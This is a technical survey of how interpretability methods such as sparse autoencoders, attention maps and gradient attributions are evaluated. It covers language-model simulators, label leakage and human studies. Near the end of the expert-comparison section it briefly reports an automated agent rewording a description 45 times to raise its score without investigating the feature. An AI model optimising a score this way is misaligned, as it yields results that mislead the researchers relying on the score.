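Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues later developed a framework for scoring descriptions written by language models. In *C2R* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues followed that framework to check a new way of training SAEs. They sampled 128 entries from each SAE. One language model wrote a short description of each entry based on 15 texts, and a second, GPT-5-mini, used the description to predict whether the entry would be active on 15 new texts. The share of correct predictions is the entry's automated interpretability score.

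Suppose five of ten new texts activate the "negated praise" entry. Given that description, the second model might identify four of them and correctly reject the five that don't activate the entry, scoring 90%. Given the description "film reviews", it would accept all ten and score 50%.

Delphi, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI, has two versions of this test. In detection, the language model judges whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, Delphi highlights some words and the model judges whether the feature is active on them. For "The film was not good", the label "negated praise" is enough for detection, but in fuzzing the model also has to work out that the feature is active on "good" and not on "film".

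A low score can result from a problem with the feature, the description or the model that applies the description, and even features of an untrained network can score high.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

*ConSim* uses a language model in place of the participants in an output prediction test. In the first phase, the language model receives a description of the classification task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. A concept is a learned feature, such as an SAE entry, and is described in the prompt by the five words that activate it most. In the second phase, the model receives texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each answer. In the third, it predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, which come without explanations. Gradient × input determines which concepts are important, so an SAE's score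 again depends partly on a gradient method.

When the prompt used the real class names, explanations did not detectably change GPT-4o-mini's predictions. *ConSim* suggests that the model may have ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself, so it also reports tests with names such as "Class_0" in place of "surgeon". In those tests, explanations clearly helped the model's predictions. Across all settings, non-negative matrix factorization, an older way of splitting activations into parts, ranked first, and SAEs tied for second with another older method. Two of Google's Gemini models gave similar rankings to GPT-4o-mini on a smaller set of tests. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

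### One protocol for SAE concepts, attributions and rationales

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and added two kinds of explanation, word attributions and written rationales. The attributions came from gradient methods and from methods that change the input and observe the output. In the rationales, a language model justifies the classifier's answer in a sentence or two. They left out attention-based methods, so their results can't rank all three methods in this comparison.

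The classifiers sorted film reviews, news articles, short biographies by occupation, and texts by emotion. Each test had 20 texts to learn from and 20 to predict, and the classifier was wrong on half of the 40. Poché and colleagues repeated every test with 50 random selections of texts and used four language models with up to 15 billion parameters as simulators.

They first used one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, to pick the best method of each kind. Among ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, LIME ranked first. It won 55% to 62% of its comparisons, but its average lead over each other method was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. None of the 45 pairwise differences was significant, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer LIME to a gradient method. Among six concept methods, a standard SAE ranked first, with significant leads of 1.3 to 1.8 points.

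The next table compares these winners with otherwise identical prompts that had no explanations. The SAE appeared in three prompts with different amounts of information.

| Simulator | SAE concepts | LIME attributions | Written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three prompts | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two of three | No significant difference | No significant difference |
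| Phi-4 | Better in all three | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two of three | Worse | Worse |

For the first three simulators, SAE concepts generally added only one to three points. The SAE led the other concept methods by about as much, so a typical concept method might have added almost nothing. The gain for Qwen is also somewhat inflated, because Qwen was used both to choose the SAE as the best method and to measure its gain. Gemma and Phi were not used to choose it, so their results are better evidence that the SAE helped a little. Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama did worse because it was the weakest of the four.

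### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

The gains may be small because the simulators mostly answered from what they already knew about the task. The strongest evidence comes from IMDb film reviews, where the simulators matched the classifier's answers only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever the prompt contained. They matched the true labels over 90% of the time, even without examples. They were judging the reviews themselves, which gives only about 50% agreement with the classifier in a test balanced in this way. A pilot of the film review trial with these simulators would have found that none of the methods helped.

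On several other datasets, prompts without examples or explanations scored above 70%. A simulator that always gave the true label would get 10 out of 20, so a simulator has to reproduce at least four of the classifier's ten mistakes to reach 14, or 70%. It can do this without information about the classifier if the same texts mislead both, such as a biography of a surgeon that reads like a physician's.

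The quality of the concepts also made little difference. In one set of biographies, the SAE's concepts for "dentist" included words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while those from a method called SVD included only words that counted against "dentist", such as "Ph.D." and "Professor". The simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling them to imitate a classifier even where they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on their own judgement.

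Poché and colleagues admit that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little new information. People can take the same shortcut, but we can't assume they do so as often as language models do.

### Label leakage

Hiding the class names blocks this shortcut, but an explanation can still leak what the labels mean. Suppose the film classifier's answers are called "A" and "B", and an explanation associates "A" with "wonderful" and "moving". A simulator can infer that "A" means praise and go back to judging the reviews itself.

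To measure the effect of leakage, Poché and colleagues built an explanation that only leaks the class names. Its concepts are the class names, so it associates "Class_0" with "surgeon". When the real names were visible, it scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation, which was not a significant difference. When the names were hidden, it beat every other concept method, scoring 2.2 points higher than the SAE and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

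The SAE was therefore about 11.6 points better than no explanation when the names were hidden. Much or all of that gain could be leakage, because "teeth" and "D.D.S." point to "dentist" almost as clearly as the word itself. The *ConSim* ranking has the same problem, since explanations clearly helped only in its tests with hidden names. Replacing the class names inside the explanations wouldn't stop the leakage, because synonyms would remain. Experimenters should include a label-leaking baseline whenever they hide class names, and give a method credit for understanding only if it beats that baseline.

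### Attributions against written rationales

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attributions with rationales on question answering. Three language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini was given one question with a model's answer and predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The attributions came from a method that changes parts of the input and measures the effect. Hong and Roth omitted gradient and attention methods, partly because of the dispute over attention.

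They turned each attribution into a sentence, such as one saying that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence of the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
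| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Sentence and word, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

For Llama 3, a random sentence from the passage added only 4.5 points, so the attribution method selected more useful sentences. However, the printed prompts for GPT-5-mini contain the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage. If those are the complete prompts, a quoted sentence helps simply by giving GPT-5-mini part of the text it needs to answer the second question. For example, one quoted sentence mentions an invention of 1804 and a patent of 1805, while the reworded version mentions only the patent. The reworded version describes the basis of the first answer just as well, but it doesn't help with a question about the invention.

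Step-by-step reasoning also helped mostly because it gave information about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

The results also depend on which model makes the predictions. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini for the Llama explanations, the gain from the most important sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, and the two models made exactly the same prediction from that explanation only 29% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning still gave a much larger gain, 17.9 points. With GPT-5-mini, adding a word to the sentence had halved the gain for Llama, even though the longer explanation contains everything in the shorter one. The added word made almost no difference with DeepSeek-R1, so the halving probably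 reflects how GPT-5-mini responds to the wording.

A single word may also be the wrong unit for an attribution. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans. In a fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scoring each word separately can mark both occurrences as important but can't show that the match between them matters. The poor result for single words in Hong and Roth's test therefore doesn't show that attribution in general works poorly. Sun argues that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

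### 97.3% agreement and a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with people and reported a match rate of 97.3% and a correlation of 0.74. The correlation suggests much weaker agreement than the match rate, which makes the model look almost interchangeable with a person. Both figures can be correct if the match rate counts single predictions and the correlation compares the scores of whole features.

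Suppose a person and a model each make 15 predictions for five features, and these are the numbers they get right:

| Feature | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 |

If they disagree on one text for feature 2 and one for feature 3, they make the same prediction 73 times out of 75, or 97.3%, but the correlation between their scores is 0.75. The features all score between 13 and 15, so a single different prediction is enough to change their order. If the scores ranged from 5 to 15, the same two disagreements would hardly change the correlation.

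The two figures can also differ when both describe single predictions, if one answer is rare. Suppose a person and a model each say "active" for 110 of 2,000 texts, and both say it for 83 of the same texts. They disagree on 54 texts, which again gives 97.3% agreement, but the correlation between their answers is 0.74. A model that always said "inactive" would agree with the person 94.5% of the time.

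A match rate is the right measure of whether a model can replace a person on a single prediction, provided it is well above the rate achieved by always giving the most common answer. The correlation matters more for ranking features. Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, whose scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE training method. The scores therefore don't depend much on which of these two related models makes the predictions, but both models could differ from people in the same way.

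Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *From Input to Output*. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation linked the texts that activate an SAE feature to the feature's effect on the output, with 4 as the pass mark. Two researchers rated 40 of the same explanations without seeing the model's scores. Their pass-or-fail judgements matched the model's on 95.0% and 92.5% of the explanations, but their rank correlations with the model were 0.81 and 0.78. If one rater gives a 4 and the other a 5, they agree on a pass, but the difference can lower the rank correlation. The sample is also small, so agreement on 38 of 40 explanations is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 99%.

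### When experts score lower than the automated descriptions

These checks compare people's and models' verdicts on the same material to see whether they agree. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether a model gives good scores to expert-written descriptions. In their study, interpretability researchers described 27 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers could test their own prompts and change a feature's activation to see how the output changed. Delphi and an automated agent, which had tools similar to the researchers', described the same features.

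The study's summary gives scores of 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates the difference, because 58% is the experts' detection score while the other two are averages of three scores.

| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

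On like-for-like averages, the experts scored 14 points lower than the agent and 16 points lower than Delphi. They were still far behind on detection and had the best score for only one of the 27 features.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the automated scores may be close to a ceiling, because many SAE features have no clean description. This could explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse on the same features. The experts trailed Delphi by about as much on easy features as on hard ones. They averaged 70.0% to Delphi's 89.5% on features that are mostly active on a single word, which should be the easiest to describe, and 59.5% to Delphi's 76.2% on the features spread over the most words.

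One feature suggests a fault in the scorer. Delphi's description, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A scorer that understood the longer description would still recognise every text with "so far", so the additions should have lowered the score only slightly unless many of the inactive texts contained the other two phrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the descriptions and had also written the automated ones, and it may apply descriptions in its own style more accurately.

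For another feature, the expert scored 55% against Delphi's 85.5% because of a flaw in the task. The expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications, which describes its effect on the output, but the detection task tests how well a description predicts which texts activate the feature. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were of this kind, and the automated methods described them wrongly without losing points for it.

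The experts may also have made mistakes. One of their descriptions, about grammatical words in unusual uses, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that this description held up in manual testing and that the experts' descriptions were better by the team's own criteria. However, they report no test in which other people applied the descriptions. Such a test would show whether the problem was the descriptions, if people also scored about 58% with them, or the scorer, if people scored 85%.

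Optimising for the score caused further problems. In one run, the agent reworded a description 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the one with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi. A score that helps to spot bad descriptions can therefore become misleading once a program selects descriptions by it.

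### When a substitute is acceptable

A language model is an acceptable substitute for human participants in early work that people will check later, such as dropping descriptions that clearly fail or finding faults in the instructions. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge, with many examples that the classifier gets wrong. Showing that people understand one method better than another requires human participants, if only to measure how the substitute's errors differ between the methods.

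This calibration has to use the same materials as the comparison. The 97.3% match rate is for written descriptions of SAE entries, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini interprets a coloured gradient map as a person does. The calibration sample should be a random selection of the test items, including the classifier's mistakes, and should cover every method, its placebo and the no-explanation condition. The human participants should resemble the intended users, and the model should get the same training examples as the person it is compared with. Changing the simulator or its prompt requires a new calibration.

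High agreement overall is not enough, because the disagreements may favour one method. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the model's scores with methods A and B in a large run, and let $\bar d_A$ and $\bar d_B$ be the average human score minus the average model score in the calibration sample. The corrected difference between the methods is

$$\hat\Delta=(M_A-M_B)+(\bar d_A-\bar d_B)$$

Suppose the model scores 70% with SAE cards and 64% with gradient maps. In the calibration sample, people score four points lower than the model with SAE cards and three points higher with gradient maps. The corrected scores are 66% for SAE cards and 67% for gradient maps, which puts gradient maps one point ahead.

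The size of the sample depends on how often people and the model disagree. With two possible answers, every disagreement means that one of them is right and the other wrong. If this happens on a share $q$ of the items, the number of independent human answers needed per method is at most about

$$n=2q\left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2$$

for a 95% interval of $\pm w$ around the corrected difference, when the model's own run is so large that its random error is negligible. For an interval of three points either way, a disagreement rate of 15% requires about 1,280 answers per method, and a rate of 2.7% requires about 230. Without the model, an experimenter would need about 1,900. With 20 answers per person and the design effect of 1.95 from the film trial, these numbers correspond to about 125, 23 and 187 people per method.

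A language model that agrees with people 97.3% of the time could save most of the cost of a trial, while one that agrees 85% of the time would save only about a third. The experimenter doesn't know the agreement rate in advance, so it makes sense to measure it for each interpretability method with a few dozen people before deciding whether the model is worth using.

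## What human studies that compare methods have found

No published study appears to have given people attention maps, gradient attributions and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for the same task. Poché and colleagues compared word attributions with SAE concepts, but used language models instead of people. The human evidence comes from narrower studies, most of which left out SAEs.

The time and number of participants needed are probably part of the reason. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 people to study two features of an image SAE, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water. For each feature, participants named the pattern in five images, then rated how active the feature would be on each of 16 patches in ten images. The two features took them 25 minutes on average, even though the researchers had cut the rating scale from eleven levels to three. Testing a fair sample of features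 would require many more people, and comparing SAEs with other methods would multiply that number.

### Word attributions for text classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates. One model classified excerpts from film reviews, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The methods were LIME; Anchor, which describes the model's behaviour around one input with a rule; the decision boundary method, which shows small edits that change the model's answer; the prototype method, which shows a similar known example; and a composite of the other four. None of them used attention or gradients.

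In about half of the trials, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's answers and predicted its answers for new inputs. They then saw the 16 inputs again with explanations and predicted the answers for the same new inputs a second time. In the other trials, they saw the model's answer to one input and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. Before seeing explanations, their accuracy was 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on census records. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added, with 95% intervals.

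| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant (p = 0.014). Even if no explanation had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. On film reviews, the interval for LIME runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about eleven, so the study doesn't show whether word attributions help there.

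Colin, Fel and colleagues object that all participants made predictions first without explanations and then with them. Practice alone could have raised the second score, and no group took the test twice without explanations to measure this effect. The prototype method also explains its own network, so its results are not for quite the same model as those of the other methods.

The experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* included a gradient method. In it, 173 crowd workers predicted whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. People can spot fake reviews only about 60% of the time, while the BERT classifier is right about 90% of the time, so participants' own judgments of the reviews were little help in predicting the classifier's answers. During training, participants saw highlighted words and could watch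 the classifier's confidence change as they typed. After every two training reviews, they worked on a test review without highlights.

The table covers the five groups that worked with BERT, each with about 25 people. The word weights came from a simple linear model that imitated BERT and gave the same answer for 88% of reviews. A review counts as flipped if the participant's edits changed the classifier's answer.

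| Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Flipped in training | Flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the predictions. Integrated gradients helped people flip more answers while the highlights were visible, but this advantage almost disappeared in the test. Only the group with the cue words flipped significantly more answers in the test than the group without explanations. The 20 cue words for each class apply to every review, whereas integrated gradients explain one review at a time.

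An SAE card also describes something that recurs across inputs, so this result gives some reason to think SAE features could help on such a task. But each cue word came with the class it counts towards, and a list of passages that activate a feature does not include that information.

People also followed highlights of little use. The first word participants replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time with LIME and 51% with integrated gradients. Yet editing the words LIME highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence less.

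### Attention maps with and without a rival

Human tests of attention maps have mostly made other comparisons. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, collected ratings that compared one kind of attention map with another. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Treviso and Martins asked people to predict a model's output from the explanation alone, and found that attention-based explanations were useful, as were erasure-based ones, which measure the effect of removing parts of the input. A high score on this task is hard to interpret, because a highlighted "awful" suggests a negative verdict to anyone who knows English, regardless of how the model used the word.

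*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) describes a test with a model that answers questions about images. Participants saw an image and a question, and judged whether the model would answer correctly. They were right 56.87% of the time with an attention map and 57.18% without one.

The attention maps failed because participants expected the model to be correct whenever it attended to a relevant part of the image. A model can attend to the right dog and still get its breed wrong. Participants found the explanations more helpful when an extra map marked regions likely to cause errors, especially when the model attended to the relevant region but answered incorrectly.

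### Attribution maps in three image settings

Gradient maps have done better with images, but their results vary with the problem. Colin, Fel and colleagues tested six attribution methods on three classifiers: the biased husky and wolf classifier, one that sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape, and an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

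The analysis covers 723 people, about 30 per group in each setting. Each of the three sessions had five training images and seven test images. A placebo group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier. The table gives each map's utility across the sessions. A utility of 1 means no better than training without maps, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
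|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on huskies and for first on leaves. Colin, Fel and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, and it is the only one with a significant improvement in two settings. But Grad-CAM has a larger average gain over those two settings, 22% compared with about 17% for SmoothGrad. An experimenter who tested only one gradient method could have reached quite different conclusions about gradient attribution.

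None of the maps helped participants with the foxes. The researchers suspect that attribution maps show where the model found its evidence but not what it found there. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, a participant still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. This explanation is supported by an automated measure, on which the highlighted regions of the two classes were most alike in the fox setting. The evidence is limited because the setting used only one pair of ImageNet categories, which the researchers chose because the classifier often got it wrong.

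*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. On ImageNet, people who also saw three similar example images were more accurate than those who saw any of the attribution maps. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, both the examples and the maps lowered accuracy compared with showing only the label and confidence.

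In the experiment in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw saliency maps noticed the highlighted features and suggested that these mattered to the classifier. The researchers caution that this need not help people make better predictions, and that a map may even distract them from important attributes it doesn't highlight. They recommend adding more general information about image features, which is roughly what dictionary methods are meant to provide.

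### Concepts against attribution maps

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to show which concepts a classifier uses, as well as which parts of an image. One example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labels "shovel". An ordinary heat map highlights part of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT traces the label to two concepts, dirt and the ski pants people often wear to shovel snow.

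CRAFT collects images that the classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and records the activations for each crop. It then uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to split the activations into parts:

$$A\approx UW^{\top},\qquad U\ge 0,\quad W\ge 0$$

Each row of $A$ contains the activations for one crop. The columns of $W$ are the concept directions, like the directions in an SAE's dictionary, and $U$ contains the strength of each concept in each crop. For example, the activation vector (3, 1, 2) could be one part of (1, 1, 0) plus two parts of (1, 0, 1). NMF can only add concepts, because no entry can be negative. It would not allow the direction (0.8, −0.6) that the SAE used in the film example.

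CRAFT estimates each concept's importance from its effect on the classifier's output. It shows people crops in which the concept is strong and a Grad-CAM map of where the concept appears in a particular image. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT in the three settings that Colin, Fel and colleagues had used for attribution maps, and report a significant improvement in two. This is the closest human evidence to a comparison between gradient maps and SAE features.

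CRAFT's participants received crops, importance estimates and gradient maps, and any of these could have helped them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an additional condition in which people saw the concepts without the maps, which partly separates the effect of the concepts from that of the maps. A placebo with randomly chosen crops would also show how much people gain just from seeing more pictures of the class.

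The result may not hold for SAEs. CRAFT learns a small set of concepts for one class, so a participant can look at all the important ones, but an SAE has thousands of features, and the experimenter has to pick a few to show.

### Neurons against dictionary features

In the largest human comparison involving a dictionary method, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested something more basic: whether the dictionary's directions are easier to recognise than single neurons. For *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, they recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 392. They used two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and the forced-choice task with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. Each participant saw either neurons or dictionary directions.

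The researchers started with 80 neurons from each classifier. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to learn ten directions from the activations of the neuron's whole layer. They kept the direction that was most often strongest across those images. In the last two experiments, they also matched the categories of the weakly and strongly activating images, so that participants couldn't choose correctly just by ruling out a category such as monkeys.

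| Experiment | Classifier | Matched categories | Neurons | NMF directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

All three differences were significant. In the last two experiments, NMF directions from deeper layers were easier to recognise (correlations with depth of 0.35 and 0.38), while neurons showed no significant trend after correction for multiple tests. ResNet50 was 3.6 points ahead of VGG16 with NMF directions, but the two classifiers did not differ significantly with neurons. Using gradient × input, the researchers found that the NMF directions mattered to the output about as much as the matching neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

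The selection rule probably accounts for some of the advantage. Suppose 180 of a neuron's top 300 images show trams and 120 show yellow flowers. The rule would tend to pick a direction for trams, so one group would see only trams while the other saw a mixture. A higher score for the first group would show that one theme is easier to recognise than two, but not that the dictionary had also captured the flowers. Generating ten random directions and choosing one by the same rule would be a useful control. The researchers also report that they only partly succeeded in matching the categories.

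These results can't be assumed to hold for standard SAEs, because Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested only NMF. They chose it because they considered it better suited to non-negative activations and more stable than SAE training. Both differences could affect how coherent the images look to people. Their dictionaries also had ten elements learned from 300 images. They left tests of dictionaries learned from a layer's activations in general to future work.

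The direct human evidence on standard SAEs includes blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues, but one author made all of them, and they covered only 162 features and neurons. The 2026 study of six vision transformers had far more participants, but it compared SAE features between models, not with another method.

### Maps drawn by people

People can also compare machine explanations with human ones. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers in writing or by highlighting words. Another 136 people then judged whether answers to such questions were correct. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and believed all the answers and explanations came from an AI.

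The five relevant groups each had 15 or 16 people. Two saw highlights for BERT's answers, one from integrated gradients and the other from conservative LRP, a related method adapted to transformers. The third group saw highlights made by people, the fourth saw only the answer highlighted in the passage, and the fifth saw no highlights.

| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
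| None | 79.2% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Answer only | 71.7% |

Participants rated human highlights significantly more helpful than integrated gradients, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale. But the group with integrated gradients made the most correct judgements, and the group with human highlights made fewer than the group with no highlights. These differences in accuracy were not significant, though the groups were too small to rule out real differences. A study would need about 345 independent judgements per group to have 80% power to detect a difference between true accuracies of 81% and 72%, and these groups had 120 to 128.

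Among participants who saw an explanation, including three groups who saw written ones, those who found the explanations more helpful tended to make fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.26). Pafla and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Across the whole study, participants rejected 5% of the correct answers but accepted 48% of the wrong ones. The correlation therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, and people who trusted it would have had an advantage if it had been right nine times out of ten.

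The human highlights show which words a person used to answer the question, so they don't explain BERT. They overlapped with the machine highlights by only about 22% to 24%. Participants may have preferred them because they marked the words the participants would have chosen themselves. The comparison is also imperfect for wrong answers, because the human highlights supported people's mistakes while the machine highlights supported BERT's. Highlighting only the answer was not significantly less helpful than the human highlights, so the ratings may mostly reflect how quickly participants could find the answer in the passage.

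### Tested and untested pairs

These results do not support a single ranking, because the methods and tasks change from one study to the next. CRAFT did well on a test where gradient maps sometimes failed, and dictionary directions were easier to recognise than neurons, but neither result establishes that SAEs belong above gradient maps. Even within a single study, a method's advantage may not carry over from one set of images to another. Grad-CAM scored 0.28 higher than the plain gradient on huskies and 0.03 lower on leaves, although the task and the scoring were the same.

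A dash in the table means there is no known human comparison. The missing comparison between attention and gradients is most likely to be in older work, because researchers were showing people both kinds of map well before they trained SAEs on language models.

| Comparison | Participants' task | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, gradient and SAE | — | — | — |
| Attention and gradient | — | — | — |
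| Attention and SAE | — | — | — |
| Gradient and SAE | — | — | — |
| Attention and no explanation | Judge whether a model will answer an image question correctly | No improvement | *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* |
| LIME, four other methods and no explanation | Predict a model's answers | Significant overall gain only for LIME on census records | Hase and Bansal |
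| Integrated gradients, LIME and no explanation | Predict and flip a text classifier's answers | No significant gain in predictions or in the final flipping test | *Explain, Edit, and Understand* |
| Six attribution methods and no explanation | Predict an image classifier's answers | Gains in two settings, none with foxes | Colin, Fel and colleagues |
| Attribution maps and CRAFT concepts | Predict an image classifier's answers | Significant improvement with CRAFT in two of three settings | Fel and colleagues |
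| Attribution maps and similar images | Judge whether a label is right | Similar images better on ImageNet, both harmful on dog breeds | *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* |
| Gradient-based and human highlights | Judge whether an answer is right | Human highlights more helpful, no significant difference in accuracy | Pafla and colleagues |
| Neurons and NMF directions | Choose the image that activates the unit | NMF ahead by 4.4 to 8.9 points | Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues |
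| Neurons and SAE features | Rate interpretability | SAE features ahead, with one rater | Bricken and colleagues |

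## Whether human scores predict faithfulness or usefulness

People can rate a method highly even when its account of the model is wrong, or correct but of no use to them. Suppose participants give the film review classifier's "negated praise" entry 4.6 out of 5 for clarity. Someone might infer that people can describe what activates the entry, that the description matches what the entry does in the classifier, or that knowing the description helps with a task. Each of these claims needs its own test that doesn't reuse the original ratings.

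To test whether people can describe the entry, an experimenter can give their descriptions to new participants and ask them to pick out which new texts activate it. The texts should include near misses such as "not on general release", which has a negation but no praise. To check a description against the computation, the experimenter can switch the entry off and see whether the output changes as the description implies. If the later layers don't use the entry, the output won't change, however well people describe its examples. Measuring usefulness requires a trial that randomly assigns people to do a task, such as finding a fault planted in the classifier, with or without the descriptions. Ratings can't replace these tests, since people found attention maps sensible even when the maps were worse than chance at identifying the decisive word.

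### Reading a feature's effect from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out a feature's role without examples or ratings. An active SAE feature adds its decoder direction to the activation vector. The language model eventually multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, so multiplying the decoder direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes.

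The film classifier has two scores, criticism and praise. The "negated praise" entry has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the classifier computes the criticism score as the dot product of the activation vector with (1, 0.5), and the praise score as its dot product with (−0.5, 0). One unit of the entry then adds 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 to the criticism score and subtracts 0.3 from the praise score. The entry has a value of 2 in "The film was not good", so switching it off should lower the criticism score by 2.0 and raise the praise score by 0.6.

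Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met these criteria. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer.

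They then switched off 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of the feature's top token. Switching off a comparison feature active at the same position caused a smaller change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features. This gap is not very surprising, because the comparison features had failed the criteria and the measured token was one that the semantic feature promotes. The test confirms that the effect occurs when the model runs, at least on each feature's strongest example.

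The weights can also reveal effects that raters would miss. A feature may change which positions the next attention layer attends to without promoting any recognisable group of tokens. Raters might find no theme in the passages that activate it and give it a low score, even though the model's answer depends on it.

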